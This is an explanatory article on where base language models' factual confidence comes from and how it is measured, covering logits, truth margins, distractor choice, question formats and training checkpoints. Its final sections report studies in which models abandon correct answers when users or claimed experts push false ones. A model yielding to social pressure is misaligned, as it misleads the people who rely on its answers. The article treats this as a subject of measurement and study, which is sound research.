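# Where the factual confidence of pretrained language models comes from

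## What a base model is and what its confidence in a fact means

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. It acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which it predicts the next piece of text over a corpus of hundreds of billions or trillions of words. This training alone can teach a model to finish the sentence "The author of *A Room of One's Own* is" with "Virginia Woolf", an example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026). For some facts, the model gives nearly all the probability to one answer, while for others two or three answers are about equally probable. These probabilities result from the text and the course of training, and nobody sets them by hand.

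### From text to probabilities

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023), a survey of more than 250 studies, gives the usual vocabulary size as 30,000 to 250,000 tokens. A common word is often a single token, while "preposterous" might split into "prepo", "ster" and "ous".

At each position in the text the network produces one raw score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Logits can be any number, positive or negative. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

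p(token) = e^(logit of that token) ÷ the sum of e^(logit) over the whole vocabulary

The results lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. Dividing one token's probability by another's cancels the sum in their denominators, so the natural logarithm of p(a)/p(b) equals the logit of a minus the logit of b. This is why researchers also use "logit" as the unit for log-odds.

Many answers are several tokens long. After a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, the model first assigns a probability to "Charles" and then, with "Charles" added to the text, to "Darwin". The probability of the whole name is the product of the two. Multiplying many probabilities soon gives inconveniently small numbers, so researchers add their logarithms instead and call the sum the answer's log-probability. It is 0 for a certain answer and becomes more negative as the answer becomes less likely.

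Training uses the same quantity. At each position, the loss is minus the log-probability that the model gave the token that actually came next. If that token had a probability of 0.60, the loss is 0.51; if it had a probability of 0.15, the loss is 1.90. The average over the corpus is the cross-entropy loss. After every batch of text, an optimisation algorithm shifts the network's weights slightly to lower this loss, without any check on whether the text is true.

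The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the corpus, so the most common answer doesn't always get a probability near 1. Suppose a phrase occurs 100 times in the corpus, followed 80 times by "Canberra" and 20 times by "Sydney". A model that gives the two cities probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20 has an average loss of 0.50 on those occurrences. An even split raises the average to 0.69. Giving Canberra 0.99 and Sydney 0.01 raises it to 0.93, because the loss is then 4.6 each time "Sydney" occurs. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) gives the general rule that, for a model free to output any probabilities, the loss is lowest when the probability of each next token equals the number of times it follows the phrase divided by the number of times the phrase occurs.

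### Base models and post-trained models

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next token of a large corpus. The chat assistants that most people use have also gone through post-training. Developers first continue training on examples of instructions with suitable responses (instruction tuning), then often on pairs of better and worse responses (preference training), and then with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well on some measure. The tutorial *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) points out that instruction tuning keeps the next-token loss and changes only the text, using a smaller, higher-quality dataset. Reinforcement learning changes the objective, adjusting the weights to increase reward rather than to match the frequencies of a corpus.

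Post-training can change a model's confidence a great deal. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) reports that instruction tuning added 10.75 logits to the lead of true answers over false ones, even without pressure on the model to change its answer. That multiplies the odds by more than 40,000. Measuring the confidence that comes from pretraining therefore requires testing the base model directly.

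The boundary between base models and post-trained models is less sharp than it used to be. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, built the base version of its Olmo 3 models in three stages, which Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe in *Olmo 3*: pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, "midtraining" on another 100 billion, and a final stage for long documents. The midtraining text includes instructions and worked-out reasoning to prepare the model for post-training. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) groups midtraining with post-training, as a way to adapt a next-token predictor to useful tasks. Developers still call a midtrained model a base model, but some of the ways it answers questions may come from text they chose for that purpose.

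### Asking a base model for a fact

*Factual Confidence of LLMs* (Mahaut, Aina and colleagues, 2024) defines a fact as a piece of information that accurately represents a state of the world. For measurement, researchers usually reduce a fact to a subject, a relation and an object, such as (France, has capital, Paris). A base model isn't trained to follow requests, so the experimenter writes the start of a sentence, giving the subject and the relation, and reads the probabilities the model assigns to possible objects. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) uses prompts such as "The Space Needle is located in the city of", which GPT models complete with "Seattle". The object has to come last because these models predict each token only from the text before it.

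The method goes back to *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019), which introduced a test called LAMA. It turned stored facts into sentences with a gap and measured how highly a model ranked the correct word among a fixed list of candidates. *BEAR* (2024), a later benchmark, divides LAMA's 41 relations into three types: one-to-one (a country has one capital, which belongs to one country), many-to-one (many countries can share one official language), and many-to-many (a country can border several others, each of which borders several more). In many-to-many relations, a model can give every correct answer a low probability without being ignorant or mistaken, for example by spreading its probability evenly over France's neighbours.

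A model's confidence in a fact can also depend on how the fact is worded. A person who is sure that Paris is a city in France is equally sure that Paris is a French city. Mahaut and colleagues tested whether the same holds for eight publicly available models, base and instruction-tuned, by rewording each statement or question up to ten times and also translating it. The models' confidence often varied across versions with the same meaning. A single probability therefore depends on both the fact and the prompt, and it takes several prompts to learn much about a model's confidence in the fact itself.

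An experimenter can also choose whether to let the model complete a sentence or to show it a finished statement and ask whether the statement is true. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, call the probability in the second case P(True). They distinguish it from P(IK), for "I know", the probability that the model will answer a question correctly when it is not shown an answer. The two can differ because recognising an answer and producing it are separate tasks.

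### Confidence, margin, accuracy and calibration

Take the prompt "The capital of Australia is" and suppose, for illustration, that a base model gives "Canberra" 0.60 and "Sydney" 0.15, with the remaining 0.25 spread thinly over the rest of the vocabulary. Its confidence in the true answer is 0.60. The lead over the best false answer is 0.60 − 0.15 = 0.45 as a difference of probabilities. As log-odds it is ln(0.60/0.15) = ln 4, or about 1.39, which means that the true answer is four times as probable as its rival. The second figure is the truth margin: the log-probability of the true answer minus that of a named false one, the distractor. (Other margin formulas exist, and they can rank the same facts differently.)

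Three invented cases show how little the size of a lead has to do with who is in the lead:

| Case | True answer | Best false answer | Difference | Truth margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, with a clear lead | 0.60 | 0.15 | +0.45 | +1.39 |
| Right, but barely | 0.30 | 0.28 | +0.02 | +0.07 |
| Wrong, with a clear lead | 0.05 | 0.80 | −0.75 | −2.77 |

A test that records only the top answer would score the first two cases the same, though slightly different wording could change the top answer in the second. In the third case the model strongly favours a wrong answer, so the truth margin is negative. A different measure, the runner-up gap, is large and positive in this case. It shows how strongly the model prefers its first choice to its second, regardless of whether either is true.

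Accuracy is the share of questions on which the top answer is true. Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy over many questions, so a single answer can't be calibrated or miscalibrated. A model that puts 0.70 on its top answer to each of 1,000 questions and gets 700 right is calibrated. If it put 0.95 on each and still got 700 right, it would be equally accurate but badly overconfident. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in text, which gives some reason to expect base models to be calibrated, though how often a claim appears in text can differ from how often such claims are true.

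In free text, a model can give the same answer in different words. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are different strings, and each takes its own share of the probability. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) deal with this in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, a study from Apple, by sampling many answers to the same question and grouping them by meaning. The semantic confidence is the share of answers in the largest group. If 14 of 20 sampled answers mean "Paris", it is 0.70.

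### Confidence in numbers and confidence in words

One could also ask a model how sure it is, but the reply is itself generated text and may not match the probabilities behind the answer. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, tested this in 30 models on eight tasks with fixed answer options. They compared the softmax probability of the option the model chose with the confidence score, from 0 to 10, that the model gave for that answer when asked. For base models they put two worked examples in the prompt, since without them such a model may not produce a score at all. Over individual questions, the correlation between the two measures averaged 0.135, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. Smaller base models tended to give an 8 or a 10 whatever the question, so their scores cannot separate confident answers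 from uncertain ones.

A second result suggests that stated confidence and token probabilities measure different things. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that stated confidence was a much better predictor of whether a model would later stand by its answer or abstain than of whether the answer was right. Token log-probabilities, after a correction for calibration, were more closely related to correctness. Zhang and colleagues warn that output probabilities are also an imperfect measure of uncertainty. They still have a clear advantage for studying pretraining because the training loss acts on them directly, while a stated "I am 90% sure" depends on how people in the corpus talk about certainty and, in a chat model, on what post-training rewarded.

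### Why the origin calls for open models

To trace a margin to its source, a researcher needs the training text, to count and read the passages about a fact. The researcher also needs checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training, to see when the margin appeared. Developers of open-weight models usually release only the final weights, but a few suites also include the training text and checkpoints.

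The most widely used is Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI and its partners. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable weights of the network), once on a public corpus called the Pile and once on a copy without near-duplicates. All 16 models trained on about 300 billion tokens, and the eight models in each set received the text in the same order. Each model has 154 checkpoints, and a published tool rebuilds the exact batch of text used at every training step. A researcher can therefore find which sentences about Canberra a given checkpoint had already been trained on. The group also used the set-up for an experiment in which they retrained models over the last 7% or 21% of the run with most masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones, and measured how the models' gender bias changed.

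Pythia's training run didn't cover the full Pile, so a count over the whole corpus can include sentences the models never saw. Izzo adds that the two largest models started from wrongly specified initial weights, which makes comparisons with the smaller ones less reliable. The Pythia models are also weak by present standards. In *Introducing Olmicro* (2026), Ai2 notes that the largest scores around chance on MMLU, a common multiple-choice test of knowledge. Ai2 released Olmicro on 30 November 2026, intended as a modern counterpart, with five base models of 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, their training data and 1,707 checkpoints. Olmo 3 offers the same openness at 7 and 32 billion parameters. Pythia still has the advantage that all its models trained on the same text. Olmicro's larger models trained on far more text than its smaller ones, so a difference in confidence between two of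 them may come from either size or training text.

The simplest account of a model's confidence is that the model reproduces the frequencies of its corpus, which can be tested when the training text is available. Izzo tested this for Pythia on a sample of strings that varied in length and number of occurrences. For 20% of them, the model's probabilities matched the corpus frequencies almost perfectly, with less than 0.6% of the probability misplaced. Agreement generally improved with model size and training. But many of the other strings showed large deviations, and common phrases with many different continuations were surprisingly hard for the models to match. Chance also affects the probabilities. When Izzo compared training runs that differed only in the order of the text and the random starting weights, the smallest models differed more from one another than from the corpus. This effect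 was weaker in the larger models.

Corpus frequencies cannot fully explain a base model's confidence in a fact, however large the model is. They exist only for strings that occur in the corpus, and a question about a fact may use wording that never appears there. The model still assigns probabilities to the possible answers and favors one over another by some margin. That margin must then come from other sentences about the same subject or from sentences about similar subjects. What in pretraining determines its size?

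## How to measure a base model's margin on a factual question

The measured size of a margin depends on how evaluators pose the question, which false answers they compare with the true one, and how they turn probabilities into a score. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) used two plausible set-ups to score six Norwegian base models that differed only in their training corpus. The two rankings were largely the reverse of each other. The model trained on MADLAD-400, a collection of web text, ranked first under one set-up and last under the other.

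### Choosing a question format

An experimenter can put a factual question to a base model in four main ways. In sentence completion, or the cloze format, the prompt contains only the question or the start of a sentence, and the experimenter reads the probability of each candidate answer as a continuation. In the lettered format, the prompt lists the candidates as A, B, C and D, and the experimenter compares the probabilities of the letters. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a school question about the main material of Earth's core, with the options basalt, iron, magma and quartz. The true answer's score is the probability of "iron" after "Answer:" in sentence completion, and the probability of "B" in the lettered format. The experimenter can also sample free answers and count how often each one appears, or show the model a finished statement and read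 the probability of "True".

Sentence completion is closest to what a base model does in training, but *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) points out that it mixes how likely a phrase is as an answer with how likely it is as text. A common phrase therefore has an advantage over a rare one whatever the question. The lettered format largely avoids this because every option has the same short form, but the model then has to connect its answer to a letter, which small base models often can't do.

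Question format can greatly change the apparent difference between two models. Gu and colleagues collected published scores on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B scored 59.4 and 60.2 with sentence completion, but 67.6 and 78.6 with lettered options. Qian and colleagues found sentence completion more informative for models of 2 billion parameters, while the lettered format became increasingly competitive in models of 7 billion or more. They also tested a hybrid in which the prompt lists the options without letters and the experimenter scores the full text of each.

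A model that can't follow the lettered format tends to pick the same letter however the options are ordered, put little probability on any of the letters, or score near chance on questions that it gets right in sentence completion. *The Shape of Wisdom* (2026) took questions that models had answered wrongly in open form and asked them again with options. Llama-3.1-8B then picked the right option in at least three of four option orders for 60% of its questions, while Llama-3.2-1B did so for only 6%. This test alone cannot show whether the smaller model doesn't know the facts or can't use the format.

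Most experimenters put a few solved examples in the prompt so that the model can infer the task, and Qian and colleagues found five examples consistently useful. But if four of the five have the answer A, the model may favour A on the real question, so Gu and colleagues chose examples that spread the answers over the letters.

Comparisons between models should use the same question format. *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (2026) reports that a base model asked by sentence completion scored 0.116 higher than its instruction-tuned version asked through chat. Both the model and the format differ in that comparison, so we can't attribute the whole difference to knowledge lost in fine-tuning.

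### Choosing the false answers

A model's margin on a factual question depends on which false answer is compared with the true one. The easiest way to get a false answer is to use the true answer to another question about the same relation. Mahaut and colleagues did this to turn a true statement about Victor Hugo's birthplace into "Victor Hugo was born in China". This statement is grammatical and names the right kind of thing, but a model needs to know very little about Hugo to reject it. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* instead used a dataset that pairs each question with several plausible wrong answers, and compared the true answer with five of them separately.

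Weak distractors inflate margins. The simplest check is to let the model answer freely and see whether its usual mistakes are on the list of distractors. If a model often says "Istanbul" when asked for the capital of Turkey and the list contains only Izmir and Bursa, the measured margin will be far too large. One remedy is to use the model's most likely wrong answer as the distractor. This gives a good idea of how close the model is to getting the question wrong, but it makes models harder to compare because the distractor varies between them. A fixed list of plausible answers is better for comparisons.

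A model can prefer the true answer to a well-matched distractor for reasons unrelated to the fact. Zheng, Warichet and colleagues (2026), in *Learning New Facts with QLoRA*, measured this effect with questions about places in small cities. They drew five distractors for each question from the answers to other questions, matching the answer type and the relation where possible. Before any fine-tuning of their own, Qwen3-4B (apparently the post-trained release) preferred the true answer in 71% of comparisons, with an average lead of 3.87 in log-probability per token. They then replaced all the names with invented identifiers, so that the model could not use what it had learned about the places. It still preferred the true answer in 58% of comparisons, with an average lead of 0.26. Zheng and colleagues attribute this remaining preference to weak biases towards certain types or patterns of answer.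 A control like this gives a more realistic zero point than assuming that a model without the relevant knowledge would score exactly 50%.

### Scoring answers of different lengths and wordings

For each candidate, the experimenter adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens. Candidates overlap when one is the beginning of another. For example, the probability of "Guinea" includes every case in which the model would go on to write "Guinea-Bissau". *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), a study of how models choose numbers, removes this overlap by multiplying each candidate's probability by the probability that the answer stops there.

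Every extra token lowers the total, so long answers start at a disadvantage. Gu and colleagues list four ways to treat the log-probability of an answer:

- leave it as it is;
- divide it by the number of tokens;
- divide it by the number of characters;
- subtract the log-probability of the same answer after the bare prompt "Answer:", without the question.

The last is pointwise mutual information, or PMI. It measures how much the question raises the probability of the answer.

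The choice can reverse the result. Take the question of who wrote *The Origin of Species*, with invented scores for two naturalists:

| Score | Charles Darwin | Alfred Russel Wallace | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | −4.20 | −5.25 | Darwin, by 1.05 |
| Divided by characters (14 and 21) | −0.30 | −0.25 | Wallace, by 0.05 |
| Log-probability without the question | −9.00 | −13.00 | |
| PMI | 4.80 | 7.75 | Wallace, by 2.95 |

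This model would write "Charles Darwin" nearly three times as often as "Alfred Russel Wallace". Wallace leads on PMI only because the name is so improbable without the question. No single correction is best for every test. Gu and colleagues tried 15 base models, and for all of them, dividing by the number of characters gave the highest accuracy on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible continuation of a text, while PMI gave the highest accuracy on OpenBookQA's science questions.

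They chose between the corrections by accuracy, not by how well each one measures a margin. Only the uncorrected score is a log-probability that the model gives. Qian and colleagues point out that a "probability" calculated from PMI can exceed 1. For a truth margin, choosing distractors of about the same length as the true answer and leaving the score uncorrected is therefore safer. If that isn't possible, the experimenter can report the margin with and without a correction and treat any fact whose margin changes sign as undecided.

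Different wordings of the same answer cause a similar problem. Suppose a model is asked which country first landed people on the Moon, and it gives "the United States" a probability of 0.20, "America" 0.12, "the USA" 0.08 and "the Soviet Union" 0.25. If we compare only "the United States" with "the Soviet Union", the margin is ln(0.20/0.25) = −0.22, and the model appears to be wrong. Adding up the three wordings of the correct answer gives ln(0.40/0.25) = +0.47. The wordings of the false answer should be added up too. If "Russia" and "the USSR" have another 0.05 each, the margin shrinks to ln(0.40/0.35) = +0.13. A sign of this problem is that the model's free answers are mostly right while the string on the answer sheet has a low probability.

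### Balancing the order of the options

In the lettered format, some models favour a particular letter. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* corrected for this by asking each two-option question with the true answer in both positions and averaging the two margins. Suppose the true answer leads by 2.0 as option A and trails by 0.8 as option B. The margin is the average, 0.6. The model's preference for the letter A is half the difference, 1.4, which is more than twice its preference for the truth. The method assumes that the letter preference is the same size whichever answer is option A. Four options can be ordered in 24 ways, and most experimenters use only a few of them.

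### The measures

Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, define several measures for questions with one correct answer and a list of incorrect ones. Two of them compare the correct answer with the others:

probability margin = p(correct) − p(most probable incorrect answer)

normalised correct probability = p(correct) ÷ sum of p over all listed answers

They average each of these over all the questions in a test. They also record the probability of the correct answer alone and the total probability of all the listed answers. Their formulas for the length-corrected versions divide the probability itself by the number of tokens or characters. Gu and colleagues divide the logarithm of the probability instead, so the two sets of corrected figures are not comparable.

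*Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* uses the two-answer log-odds margin, the truth margin of the previous section:

truth margin = log p(true answer) − log p(distractor)

With only two candidates, this contains the same information as the normalised correct probability, which equals 1/(1 + e^(−truth margin)). With more candidates the two can move apart. The formula for the runner-up gap is similar:

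runner-up gap = log p(model's top answer) − log p(its second answer)

Semantic confidence, the share of sampled answers with the most common meaning, accounts for different wordings but gives only a rough figure. With 20 samples, a true value of 0.60 has a standard error of about 0.11. An answer with a probability of 1% will not appear in about four out of five sets of 20 samples, so sampling is a poor way to measure how much less likely a model is to give a rare correct answer than a common wrong one.

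The contrastive posterior turns the question round. Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, take a complete claim and measure how probable its text is after a prompt such as "The following statement is factually true:" and after the same prompt with "false". They calculate:

evidence = (log p(claim after the "true" prompt) − log p(claim after the "false" prompt)) ÷ number of tokens

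contrastive posterior = 1/(1 + e^(−(evidence + prior log-odds)))

They average the evidence over five pairs of prompts. The prior log-odds are 0 if half of the claims in the test are true. The formula comes from Bayes' rule. The odds that a claim is true equal the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the claim's probability among true statements to its probability among false ones. The formula is appealing because familiar words or a common sentence pattern make a claim more probable after both prompts, and the subtraction cancels this shared effect. Srey and colleagues prove a bound for the version without division by length. If the errors in the two log-probabilities have the same mean, the same variance σ² and a correlation ρ, and the prior is right, the calibration error is at most σ√(1 − ρ)/(2√2), which falls to zero as the two errors become identical.

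Srey and colleagues tested the contrastive posterior on true and false statements in eight languages, with 12 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models. For base models without a chat template, it scored a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one 74% of the time, compared with 78% for a version of P(True) that compares the probabilities of "True" and "False". The contrastive posterior was better calibrated, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.14, compared with 0.18 for P(True). Part of this advantage may be less useful than it looks. Across all the models, the gap was smallest in Hindi and Thai, but the method separated true from false statements only weakly in those languages because its values bunched near 0.5. Good calibration also depends on knowing what share of the claims is true. When Srey and colleagues made the share of false claims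 very high or very low without adjusting the prior, the gap rose from about 0.1 to 0.4.

### One question at two checkpoints

Suppose an experimenter prompts two checkpoints of the same base model with "The capital of Turkey is". The listed answers are Ankara, Istanbul, Izmir and Bursa. At the earlier checkpoint, their probabilities are 0.12, 0.04, 0.02 and 0.02, and the remaining 0.80 goes to other text, such as "the city of". At the later checkpoint, the probabilities are 0.45, 0.30, 0.03 and 0.02.

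For semantic confidence, suppose that 10 of 20 sampled answers mean Ankara at the earlier checkpoint and 12 of 20 at the later one. For the contrastive posterior, the claim "The capital of Turkey is Ankara." has eight tokens, counting the full stop and an end marker. Suppose its log-probability is higher after the "true" prompt by 0.4 at the earlier checkpoint and by 1.6 at the later one. Dividing by the eight tokens gives evidence of 0.05 and 0.20.

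| Measure | Earlier | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Ankara" | 0.12 | 0.45 | up |
| Probability margin | 0.08 | 0.15 | up |
| Normalised correct probability | 0.60 | 0.56 | down |
| Truth margin over "Istanbul" | 1.10 | 0.41 | down |
| Truth margin over "Izmir" | 1.79 | 2.71 | up |
| Runner-up gap among the listed answers | 1.10 | 0.41 | down |
| Semantic confidence | 0.50 | 0.60 | up |
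| Contrastive posterior | 0.51 | 0.55 | up |

The model became much more likely to write "Ankara" as the capital, but the probability of "Istanbul" grew by a larger factor. The correct answer was three times as probable as its closest rival and is now only one and a half times as probable. The probability margin still rose, because it equals the total probability of the listed answers multiplied by the difference between the top two shares of that total. It was 0.20 × (0.60 − 0.20) = 0.08 at first and 0.80 × (0.5625 − 0.375) = 0.15 later. The lead in shares more than halved, but the total quadrupled. A model can therefore improve its probability margin just by learning to reply with the name of a Turkish city.

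The rows for Istanbul and Izmir show how much the choice of distractor matters. An experimenter who used only Izmir would have reported growing confidence. The small rise in semantic confidence is well within sampling error. The contrastive posterior stays close to 0.5 because dividing by eight tokens shrinks the evidence. Without that division, it would be 0.83 at the later checkpoint.

If Ankara and Istanbul swapped probabilities at the later checkpoint, the truth margin and the probability margin would become negative. The runner-up gap would stay the same, and semantic confidence could be just as high.

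The truth margin over a plausible distractor is the most useful of these measures for tracing confidence to its source. It compares two specific answers, it doesn't change when the model only learns what kind of answer to give, and it is in the same units as the logits that training adjusts. The probability of the true answer and the total probability of all the listed answers are also worth reporting, because a margin of 1.10 means less if the two answers together have a probability of one in a thousand.

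### Why a more probable truth can have a smaller margin

The pattern in the invented example also occurs in real models. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) scored five families of open models, including Pythia, on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. As training compute increased, the probabilities of both the correct and incorrect answers tended to rise. But among questions where the correct answer had the same probability, the probability of the incorrect answers could differ by many orders of magnitude.

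This is probably because much of what a model learns raises the probability of true and false answers alike. From text about Turkey, it learns that the names of Turkish cities are probable in such a sentence, which makes Istanbul more probable as well as Ankara. Magnusson and colleagues similarly suggest that a high total probability may be a sign that a model has seen text from the subject area. The truth margin grows only if the log-probability of the true answer rises by more than that of the false one. In the example, Ankara became 3.75 times as probable and Istanbul 7.5 times, so the margin fell by ln 2, or 0.69.

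Schaeffer and colleagues show that accuracy depends on how a model distributes probability among the incorrect options. If the correct answer to a four-option question has a probability of 0.4, the model is right if the other 0.6 is spread evenly over the three incorrect options and wrong if one of them gets all of it. They also found that, on ARC-Challenge, the log-probability of the correct answer correlated with training compute at above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. When they divided the probability of the correct answer by the total for all the options, only 40% of the questions had a correlation that high. A margin also depends on the probabilities of the incorrect answers, which are harder to predict from compute than the probability of the correct one.

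For some purposes, a score doesn't need to compare the correct answer with false ones. Magnusson and colleagues tried to use small models to predict which training corpus would produce the best model of 1 billion parameters. At most small scales, the probability of the correct answer and the total probability of all the answers predicted this at least as well as any other measure, including accuracy and the probability margin. But a score can predict the value of a corpus by reflecting a model's familiarity with a subject, and a measure of preference for the truth needs to remove the effect of that familiarity.

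### Combining questions and comparing models

A single wording of a question can give an unrepresentative margin, so the experimenter should average the margin over several wordings, then over distractors, and then over questions. Qian and colleagues found that using several prompts consistently helped, whether they took the average or the best result. The average is safer for a margin, because the best result comes from whichever wording happens to favour the true answer most. A few very large margins can outweigh many small negative ones in the average over questions, so it helps to report the median and the share of questions with a negative margin as well.

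Some studies remove questions before averaging the margins. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* kept only comparisons in which the true answer already scored higher than the false one, and only questions that the model answered correctly at least once in 20 free attempts. This suited a study of how models abandon correct answers under pressure, but the filtered average would make a model's beliefs look more accurate than they are. If five margins are −3, −1, 0.5, 2 and 4, their average is 0.5. Without the negative ones, it is 2.17. A distribution of margins that stops abruptly at zero is a sign of such a filter. Filtering each model separately also leaves a different set of questions for each, and a weak model's set may contain only the easiest, so the study compared pairs of models only on the items kept for both.

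The last difficulty is that models differ in the scale of their logits. Doubling all of a model's logits doubles every truth margin between single-token answers without changing which answer ranks first. *TCMQA* (2026), a benchmark on traditional Chinese medicine, compared the margins of several model families, including instruction-tuned models. Accuracy rose with the margin in every family, but margins reached 20 in Qwen2.5 and Gemma 4 and stayed within a much narrower range in Qwen3.5. A margin of 3 could therefore be modest for one model and large for another. If two models have similar accuracy but very different margins, that is a sign that their logits differ in scale.

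An experimenter can divide each margin by the standard deviation of all that model's margins. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* made this adjustment when it compared how far pressure moved different models. The adjusted figure no longer shows how many times more probable the true answer is, and it depends on which questions are in the test. The adjustment can also remove a real difference in certainty between models. An experimenter who wants to know whether a common fact has a larger margin than a rare one can more simply compare the two within one model, where both margins are on the same scale.

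## What margins base models hold before fine-tuning

On a multiple-choice question, a base model with at least 7 billion parameters typically makes its first choice 7 to 150 times as probable as its second. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measured this by reading the logits of the answer letters on MMLU questions. They tested Llama-3.1 base models of 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 base models of 7 to 72 billion. At every size, the top letter's logit was 2 to 5 higher than the runner-up's. The first choice can have up to 0.88 of the probability shared by the listed options when this gap is 2, and up to 0.99 when it is 5.

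Many of these gaps occur where the model's answer is wrong. The study's main experiments used four base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which answered only 56% to 71% of the MMLU questions correctly.

### Truth margins and model size

*Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* measured truth margins in 56 open models from six families, with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters. The paper studies how models give up correct answers under social pressure, but it measured these margins on two-option questions without any pressure.

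These margins are for facts that the models recall reliably. One of the study's two filters required only one correct answer in 20 free attempts, but the model had answered the median question that passed it correctly 19 times out of 20. Only 6.6% of the questions passed with a single correct attempt.

Within each family, the study compared the smallest model with the largest, separately for base and instruction-tuned models. It also compared base models with tuned models of the same family and size. Raising e to the power of each change gives the factor by which the odds of the true answer grew:

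| Comparison | Median change in truth margin | Odds multiplied by about |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest to largest base model | +2.88 | 18 |
| Smallest to largest tuned model | +7.68 | 2,200 |
| Base model to tuned model of the same size | +10.75 | 47,000 |

If a small base model gives Canberra three times the probability of Sydney, a large base model in the same family would give it about 53 times the probability, assuming the median gain. Pretraining a larger model therefore noticeably widens the margin on facts that both models already get right.

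This seems to conflict with Yao and colleagues, who found that size added little to a base model's gap. But their smallest models had 7 billion parameters, while the other study went down to 0.3 billion, so much of the growth may occur below 7 billion. Some of the growth may also come from the lettered format, since a larger model that handles letters better will have a larger measured margin even if it knows the fact no better. The two studies also used different measures, the truth margin and the runner-up gap.

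### How wording and format change the margin

Margins can be much larger than 5 logits when the candidate answers are whole sentences, and their direction can depend on how the experimenter frames the subject. Sanchez (2026), in *Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters*, tested Qwen3-8B-Base on 31 facts about politically sensitive topics in China. For each fact, Sanchez compared the log-probability of a true sentence with that of the most probable false one. The false sentences followed the kind of account that a censored model would give. Sanchez sorted the facts into four levels, from neutral to provocative:

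| Framing | True sentence preferred | Mean margin |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 8 of 9 (89%) | +3.95 |
| Pointed | 2 of 9 (22%) | −4.42 |
| Accusatory | 3 of 8 (38%) | −2.30 |
| Provocative | 1 of 5 (20%) | −6.18 |

Sanchez's test can't establish the paper's conclusion that the model has the knowledge and suppresses it as the framing becomes more intense, because the facts changed along with the framing. The neutral true sentence about Tiananmen Square said that the government had deployed military forces against civilian protesters in 1989, and had a margin of +17.96. The provocative one said that mainland China censors discussion of the massacre, and had a margin of −17.56. A model could have learned the first fact and not the second. The sample is also small, and the pattern is uneven. The accusatory sentence about Tiananmen had a margin of +12.22, while the neutral one about the origins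 of COVID-19 had −9.77.

The clearest difference is between the neutral facts and all the others. Among the others, the model preferred the true sentence in 6 of 22 cases. Since this is a base model, the false preferences can't come from post-training. They may reflect the text in the corpus, the relative lengths and styles of the sentences, or both. Measuring the effect of framing itself would require an experiment that held the fact constant and changed only the prompt.

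The format of the prompt can make a base model's preferences almost disappear. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, gave the Llama-3.1-8B base model the same multiple-choice questions as plain text and in a chat template, the markers that separate a user's message from an assistant's reply. The model answered 48% correctly in plain text and 3% in the template. Four of the six base models they tested gave almost no correct answers in chat format. The Llama model clearly had the information it needed to answer correctly, but the chat format failed to elicit it. Testing the base and fine-tuned models only in chat format would therefore make knowledge from pretraining look like a result of fine-tuning.

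This doesn't happen in every set-up. Yao and colleagues put an opening "Answer:" after the chat markers, and the template changed the median gap by less than half a logit for most of their base models. The exception was Llama-3.1, whose gap fell by up to 1.3 logits.

### How large a push a base margin can withstand

Another way to judge a margin is by the shift needed to overturn it. Suppose a true answer leads a false one by 2 logits, and the user then says the false answer is correct. If this moves the log-odds 3 logits towards the false answer, the margin becomes −1 and the model's answer changes. With an initial margin of 5, the same shift would leave the true answer ahead by 2. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* therefore separates each answer change into the truth margin before the pressure and the shift the pressure causes, called manipulation sensitivity. A model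 can change its answer less often because it started with a larger margin, because the pressure moved it less, or both.

The study tried 13 kinds of added text. With results pooled across all the models, an expert's claim changed 55% of correct answers, and an offer of money for the false answer changed 33%. A user's statement of a false belief changed 17% when the user was very unsure and 47% when the user was very sure. Statements about the user that endorsed no answer changed fewer than 1%.

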